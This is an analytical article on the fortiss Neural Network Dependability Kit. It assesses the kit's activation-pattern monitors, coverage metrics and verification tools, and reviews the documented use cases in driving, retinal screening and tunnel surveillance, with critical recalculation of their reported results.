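Suppose a layer has three neurons and a single stored pattern, 001. Ignoring the first position adds 101, ignoring the second adds 011, and ignoring the third adds 000. The set for γ = 1 is therefore {001, 101, 011, 000}. With γ = 2 the set contains every pattern except 110, and with γ = 3 it contains all eight, so the monitor could never warn.

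The monitor stores the sets as binary decision diagrams, graphs that test one neuron at a time and merge identical branches. Looking up a pattern takes at most one step per neuron, however many patterns the set contains. The diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so for larger layers Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons that most influence the class in question.

They tested the monitor on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a network that misclassified 1.19% of the validation images:

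| γ | Images with a warning | Errors among the warnings | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 16% |

The last column is calculated from the others. For γ = 0, 7.66% × 10.70% ÷ 1.19% is about 69%. Cheng and colleagues emphasise the result for γ = 2, where the monitor gives no warning on 99.4% of images and almost a third of its warnings correspond to real errors, but at that setting it misses 84% of the errors. The patterns carry some information, since random warnings on 0.6% of images would catch only 0.6% of errors, but a car that relied on this monitor alone would act on most of its network's mistakes.

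The second test used German traffic signs. The network's overall error rate was 3.27%, and the monitor covered only the stop sign and a quarter of the 84 neurons in the layer:

| γ | Images with a warning | Errors among the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

These percentages fit a sample of 240 images. If that is the sample size, warnings fell from 79 to 11 as γ rose, while the errors among them fell only from eight to six. That is a very good trade-off, though the evidence is only eight images. The share of errors caught is unknown, because the 3.27% applies to all 43 kinds of sign. Both tests used validation images, which engineers are also supposed to use to choose γ, so results on new images could be somewhat worse.

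### New patterns and wrong decisions

A warning proves that no correctly classified training image of the predicted class produced the current pattern, or one within distance γ of it. This holds without statistical assumptions, even on roads quite unlike the test data. Cheng and colleagues argue that such a "sure guarantee" makes the monitor easier to certify.

A warning guarantees only that the pattern is new, and the decision may still be right. At the rates for γ = 0, the monitor would issue 766 warnings on 10,000 digits, 684 of them for correct answers. It would also miss 37 of the 119 errors because their patterns are familiar. Such misses are to be expected, since the monitor ignores how strongly a neuron responds, and an unfamiliar object can activate the same neurons as a familiar one.

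In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) make the general point that whether data is familiar does not determine whether it is safe. They recommend judging monitors by how well they detect wrong predictions. By that standard, a safety case should report the share of wrong predictions that the monitor catches. Readers of the fortiss paper have to calculate this share themselves.

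Novelty warnings are still useful after the drive, because frequent warnings can show developers that conditions have changed since they collected their data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes how such warnings can lead to retraining and a revised safety case. A monitor can be useful for this purpose even if it misses many individual errors.

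### Later monitors

When Cheng tried such monitors on a laboratory race track, tiny changes in lighting set off false alarms. To prevent this, *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) uses interval propagation when building the monitor. For each training image, this gives the range of values each monitored neuron could take if the input changed by up to a small amount Δ. If the range crosses the on-off threshold, the stored pattern accepts either value for that neuron. As a result, no input within Δ of a training image can cause a warning.

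False alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125% of images, while the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. If false alarms are evenly spread, a camera that takes ten images a second would trigger one every 80 seconds instead of every 16, which is still too often for a car that brakes at each warning. Cheng also found that some monitors with no false alarms hardly ever warned about anything.

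Other researchers have changed how monitors record what is familiar. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, describe a successor that stores the patterns in plain arrays, which a GPU can search in parallel. It also covers convolutional layers, the image-filtering layers of a vision network. They count it among the state-of-the-art detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Other monitors group the training values into clusters and record a separate set of ranges for each, so they no longer treat the empty space between clusters as familiar.

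The best layer to monitor is still an open question. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) describes a monitor for objects missed by a laser-based detector that worked better on earlier layers than on the final one. This result counts against favouring layers near the output, as the toolbox does, and is consistent with the toolbox's trouble with vehicles in adjacent lanes. Ferreira and colleagues find conflicting results across the field and no agreed guidelines on which layer or technique to use.

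Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor covers all risks. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) accordingly separates checks on operating conditions, on how far an input differs from the training data, and on unusual behaviour inside the network. The scheme was tried on runway detection for landing aircraft. The fortiss monitor is of the last kind, so a car would need other checks to detect, for example, that it is driving in snow, a condition it is not approved for.

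### What verifiers can prove in 2026

Verification tools have advanced far beyond the toolbox's own engine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools combine bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound. Branch and bound splits a hard problem into cases, such as a neuron being on or off, and computes tighter bounds for each.

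The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled all 186 questions about a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. It took at most about two minutes per question, whereas some had taken days when researchers first posed them. It also proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and 66 of 72 for a reduced version of YOLO, the type of detector that finds vehicles for the front-car selector. For three traffic-sign networks, however, it found counterexamples to 36 of 45 robustness properties, and no tool proved any of the 45.

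Verifiers still make mistakes. The organisers counted one incorrect answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Vibecheck, a "vibe-coded" tool (AI wrote much of its code), came second with no incorrect answers. Rounding is another difficulty. On an adaptive cruise control benchmark, α,β-CROWN answered all 50 questions and found 16 counterexamples, while two other tools found 17, so α,β-CROWN must have proved at least one property for which another tool found a counterexample. This is probably because the rules accept counterexamples that miss the forbidden region by up to 0.0001, so engineers would be wise to prove properties with some margin.

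Many of the image benchmarks test whether small changes to one picture can alter the network's output, which is much easier to specify than a bend in the road. A team repeating the Audi study could probably use a current verifier to analyse more of the network, but would still need a recogniser for bends and an estimate of its errors.

Researchers have also made progress on connecting such proofs to the behaviour of a whole vehicle, a link that the fortiss safety argument lacks. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) derives a specification for the network from a safety property of the complete system. A network verifier checks that the network meets this specification, and engineers prove the rest in a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. This approach suits a network like the front-car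 selector, whose inputs are positions and sizes, better than one that takes raw camera images.

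## Where the toolbox has been used and what came of it

Cheng and colleagues, who developed the toolbox, claim one use of it in a car. They say a proprietary version was used on a level-3 component that Audi developed for motorway manoeuvres. They write in the abstract of their paper that it helped to "improve the quality" of the component, but in the introduction only that it helped to "understand" that quality. These claims differ because engineers can learn that a network is weak without improving it. The paper gives no measurements for either claim, such as error rates before and after the toolbox was used, and does not list any faults the toolbox found.

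The closest to a detailed account is the waypoint study, which Cheng and colleagues wrote with a co-author from Audi. They proved one property and left another open. The study's network may or may not be the component in the claim. *AI Engineering*, the 2020 annual report from fortiss, says that fortiss validated the toolbox's metrics on "research datasets and two practical use cases". Neither use case involves a car, which confidentiality could explain. As of December 2026, there is no sign of a public account from Audi or DENSO of what the toolbox changed in a vehicle. Audi did continue to fund research in the area, though this doesn't show that it used the toolbox. The University of Twente's *Development of methods and tools for AI safety verification* describes a doctoral project on AI in the interface between driver and car, which Audi funded from July 2021 to December 2025.

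The two documented projects came from FED4SAE, an EU-funded programme that gives start-ups and smaller companies access to technology and expertise. In 2019 and 2020 fortiss worked with Ubotica Technologies, an Irish company that builds image-analysis systems for small devices, and ISSD, a company in Ankara that monitors road tunnels. The main source for both projects is *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments*, written by staff of fortiss, Ubotica and ISSD, so the people who assessed the toolbox also supplied or used it.

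### Retinal screening at Ubotica

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Early treatment can often save a patient's sight, but few countries have national screening programmes. Ubotica trained a network to detect signs of the disease, using 35,000 freely available photographs that experts had already classified. The network had to fit on an Intel chip inside the camera. Holger Pfeifer, who headed fortiss's work on software dependability, explains in the MEDICA trade fair interview *Deep learning how artificial neural networks can support diagnostics* that running the network there would avoid sending patients' images to a cloud service.

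The developers measured how many on-off combinations the images produced across pairs of neurons, and found that this coverage fell during training. One entry in the project paper lists 176,847 combinations out of 523,264, or 33.8%. The total is the number of possible combinations across all pairs in a layer of 512 neurons. Coverage is lower than the percentage suggests, because any two neurons always show at least one of their four combinations, so a layer in which nothing ever changed would still score 25%. A score of 33.8% would result if about 84 neurons switched freely and the other 428 stayed permanently on or off.

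In the toolbox's safety argument, low coverage is a reason to collect more varied test images. Ubotica's developers took it as a sign that the network was too big, and pruned it. Removing 74% of the neurons lowered accuracy only from 0.770 to 0.769, which would be three or four images in a test set of 3,500. This is probably the toolbox's clearest documented benefit. Deleting a neuron that is off for every image in a dataset doesn't change the network's answers on those images. But some of the removed neurons might have responded to a rare form of the disease that was missing from the data, and an accuracy test on similar photographs would not reveal the loss.

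fortiss also reports that accuracy rose from 69% to 77% over the project, and attributes the gain to a refined application and model structure. The developers saw that the old network still responded to arbitrary features from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, while the newly trained one responded to features relevant to the disease. The toolbox may well have helped them to notice this. But developers usually improve a network as they work on it, and nobody trained a second network without the toolbox for comparison. An accuracy of 77% is also hard to judge by itself. If three quarters of the photographs showed healthy eyes, a program that always answered "healthy" would score 75% and miss every patient.

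### What the retinal monitor caught

Ubotica also used the activation-pattern monitor, but stored each training pattern with the image that produced it. If a new photograph produces a familiar pattern, the program shows the doctor the matching training images. Otherwise, it issues a warning.

The project paper reports a test on 3,483 images at distance 0, where only an exact match counts as familiar. The network got 784 of them wrong. The monitor issued 27 warnings, nine of which were for wrong answers. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction:

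| | Network right | Network wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| No warning | 2,681 | 775 | 3,456 |
| Total | 2,699 | 784 | 3,483 |

The monitor therefore caught 9 of 784 errors, or 1.1%. On handwritten digits it had caught about 69% at the same setting. A random choice of 27 images would include about six errors on average, and nine or more roughly 13% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence that the warnings are related to errors. A larger distance could only have reduced the number of warnings.

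fortiss reads the outcome quite differently. Its annual report sums up this part of the project with the statement that the network's decision "was supported by prior similarities in the training data". In the monitor's own terms that is correct, since 99.2% of the images produced a familiar pattern. But the network was wrong on 22.4% of the images with a familiar pattern and on 22.5% of all images. A doctor who learned that the monitor had found support for a decision would have almost no more reason to believe it than before.

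One possible cause is the inactivity that also made pruning easy. If few neurons in a layer ever change state, the layer can produce only a limited number of patterns, and healthy and diseased eyes will often share them. Separate pattern sets for each class don't help when the network confuses two eyes that produce the same pattern.

The retrieval of similar images is more promising, because it gives the doctor something to check. In *Success story NNDK*, fortiss presents it as a way for the examiner to verify the system's decision independently, and as a component that "reinforces trust". Those two aims can conflict. For the 775 errors without a warning, the doctor would have seen matching training images too. If the store contained only correctly classified images, as in the original monitor, all the retrieved images would carry the same diagnosis as the network's wrong answer. An attentive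 doctor might notice that they don't resemble the patient's retina, but a busy one might take them as confirmation. Finding out which happens more often would require a trial in which doctors read the same photographs with and without the retrieved images.

The system was a prototype. Pfeifer said the project tested feasibility and did not analyse the regulatory requirements for a medical device. In a November press release, *Medical technology* (2021), fortiss wrote that Ubotica was working with camera manufacturers and the Irish public health service to bring the system to market. No product appears to have followed by December 2026.

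### Road tunnels at ISSD

ISSD makes software that monitors tunnel cameras and raises an alarm when it detects a stationary vehicle or a pedestrian. Its existing system used conventional image analysis and gave many false alarms, a serious nuisance for operators who watch dozens of screens. ISSD wanted to replace this system with a neural network, and fortiss provided technical coaching.

The toolbox revealed two problems. Very few neurons were active for either class, which again suggested pruning. The bigger problem was noise. Perturbation loss, the drop in confidence when an image is altered, averaged 95%. The developers added altered images to the training data and trained new networks, whose average losses ranged from 92% to 94.5%. A network that began with complete confidence in the right answer would have kept 5% under noise before the extra training and at most 8% afterwards. fortiss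 counts greater robustness among the toolbox's benefits, but the improvement here was 0.5 to 3 percentage points.

The 95% figure alone doesn't show how serious the problem is, because that depends on how realistic the noise was. If the alterations resembled the effects of a dirty lens or a poor connection on a tunnel camera, the network was still close to useless in those conditions. If they were much harsher than anything in a tunnel, the figure is weak evidence of the system's reliability, and reducing it was never very important.

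ISSD then compared its old and new systems in a 32-minute test:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicles found, of 97 | 78 | 97 |
| Pedestrians found, of 186 | 180 | 186 |
| False alarms | 57 | 27 |

The new system missed nothing, whereas the old one had missed one stationary vehicle in five. False alarms fell from 25 to 9 in one of the two categories and from 32 to 18 in the other, a 53% drop overall. In *Case study Smart Tunnel*, fortiss gives the reduction as around 50% and adds that detection became faster and the hardware cost per video stream fell. The sample is small for a safety system. Even if the 97 vehicles were independent cases, the new system could find all of them and still have a true miss rate of up to about 3%. It still gave a false alarm every 71 seconds on average, compared with every 34 seconds for the old one.

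None of this improvement can be credited to the toolbox. ISSD replaced its conventional image analysis with a deep neural network, and a network trained without help from fortiss might have done just as well. To isolate the toolbox's effect, the test would have had to include such a network. Running the network from before the noise training on the same 32 minutes would have been easier, and would at least have shown whether a better perturbation score went with fewer missed vehicles. The score hardly moved, so the noise training probably doesn't account for much of the gain. fortiss's own case study credits deep learning and the coaching, and doesn't mention the toolbox.

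### The parts that neither project used

Both projects used neuron coverage, perturbation loss and the activation-pattern monitor. Neither used scenario coverage or formal verification, or built a safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation, although these parts of the toolbox are the most closely connected to a safety case.

To measure scenario coverage, Ubotica would have needed each photograph to have labels for conditions such as camera type, the patient's age and other eye diseases, as well as a diagnosis. A public collection may not include that information. Scenario coverage suits a tunnel much better because the cameras don't move, the number of lanes is fixed, and a short list of conditions such as lighting, smoke, traffic density and vehicle type would describe much of what can happen. ISSD might have learned more from a table of missing combinations of these conditions than from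 a noise score that barely changed.

Formal verification would have been harder in either project, because nobody can define a diseased retina or a person walking along a tunnel wall as a constraint on pixels. A team could have trained a second network to recognise them, as in the Audi study, but for a yes-or-no diagnosis that network would do the same job as the one under test.

Ubotica's project was a feasibility study, and a safety argument makes most sense for a product that needs approval. The project included neither a structured safety argument nor an analysis of the regulations, so it does little to support fortiss's conclusion that integrating safety engineering principles early is crucial in regulated sectors.

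### Upkeep, reuse and successors

Cheng and colleagues call the toolbox a research tool in the instructions for the public code, and it takes some effort to run. They warn that both free solvers may crash and note that the standard installation leaves out TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library. To run the object-detection example, a user must download two other projects and apply a set of changes to one of them by hand. Such instructions tend to stop working as the other projects change, unless somebody maintains them.

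There is little evidence that anyone uses the toolbox. The Ecosyste.ms entry *GitHub / dependable-ai / nn-dependability-kit* has data on the repository from about spring 2023, when 33 users had bookmarked it with a star, nine had made their own copies, and 25 issues were open. The code had not changed for some months by then, though it may have changed since. Stars undercount users, because engineers at a carmaker can download the code without leaving a trace. Even so, these numbers are low for a tool released nearly five years earlier. The GitHub account dependable-ai contains only this repository and lists no public members.

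fortiss has not withdrawn it. In 2026 the institute's *Software* page lists the toolbox among nine open-source tools, which it describes as research prototypes and for which it accepts no liability. It names none of them as a successor, though two cover neighbouring ground. Evidential Toolbus 2 generates and tracks the evidence for an assurance case throughout development, which is the part of the work that the 2018 diagram left to its users. OpenSBT searches simulations for situations in which an automated driving system fails.

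The research has lasted better than the code. The ICCAD paper was still being cited in 2026, but researchers can cite a paper without running its software. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan cite a 2023 paper from CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, on using binary activation patterns to detect unfamiliar inputs. fortiss also took part in *KI Absicherung*, a German project on safety arguments for AI in highly automated vehicles, where it worked on two of the toolbox's main subjects, measuring the completeness of test data and developing a safety argument for a perception network.

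Even the original partners moved on to other tools for runtime monitoring. fortiss and DENSO both took part in FOCETA, a later EU project, according to the affiliations listed in *Continuous Engineering for Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, the tools FOCETA developed to detect errors in object detection were DeepBox and LiMP.

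For engineers choosing a monitor, the closest replacement is probably *Monitizer* (2024), a separate open-source tool with 19 monitors, nine data sets and 15 networks. The user sets an objective, and the tool tunes a monitor to meet it and evaluates the result. Ubotica chose a monitor that missed 99% of the errors. With a tool like this, it could have first compared several monitors against an objective such as catching as many wrong diagnoses as possible at a tolerable rate of false alarms.
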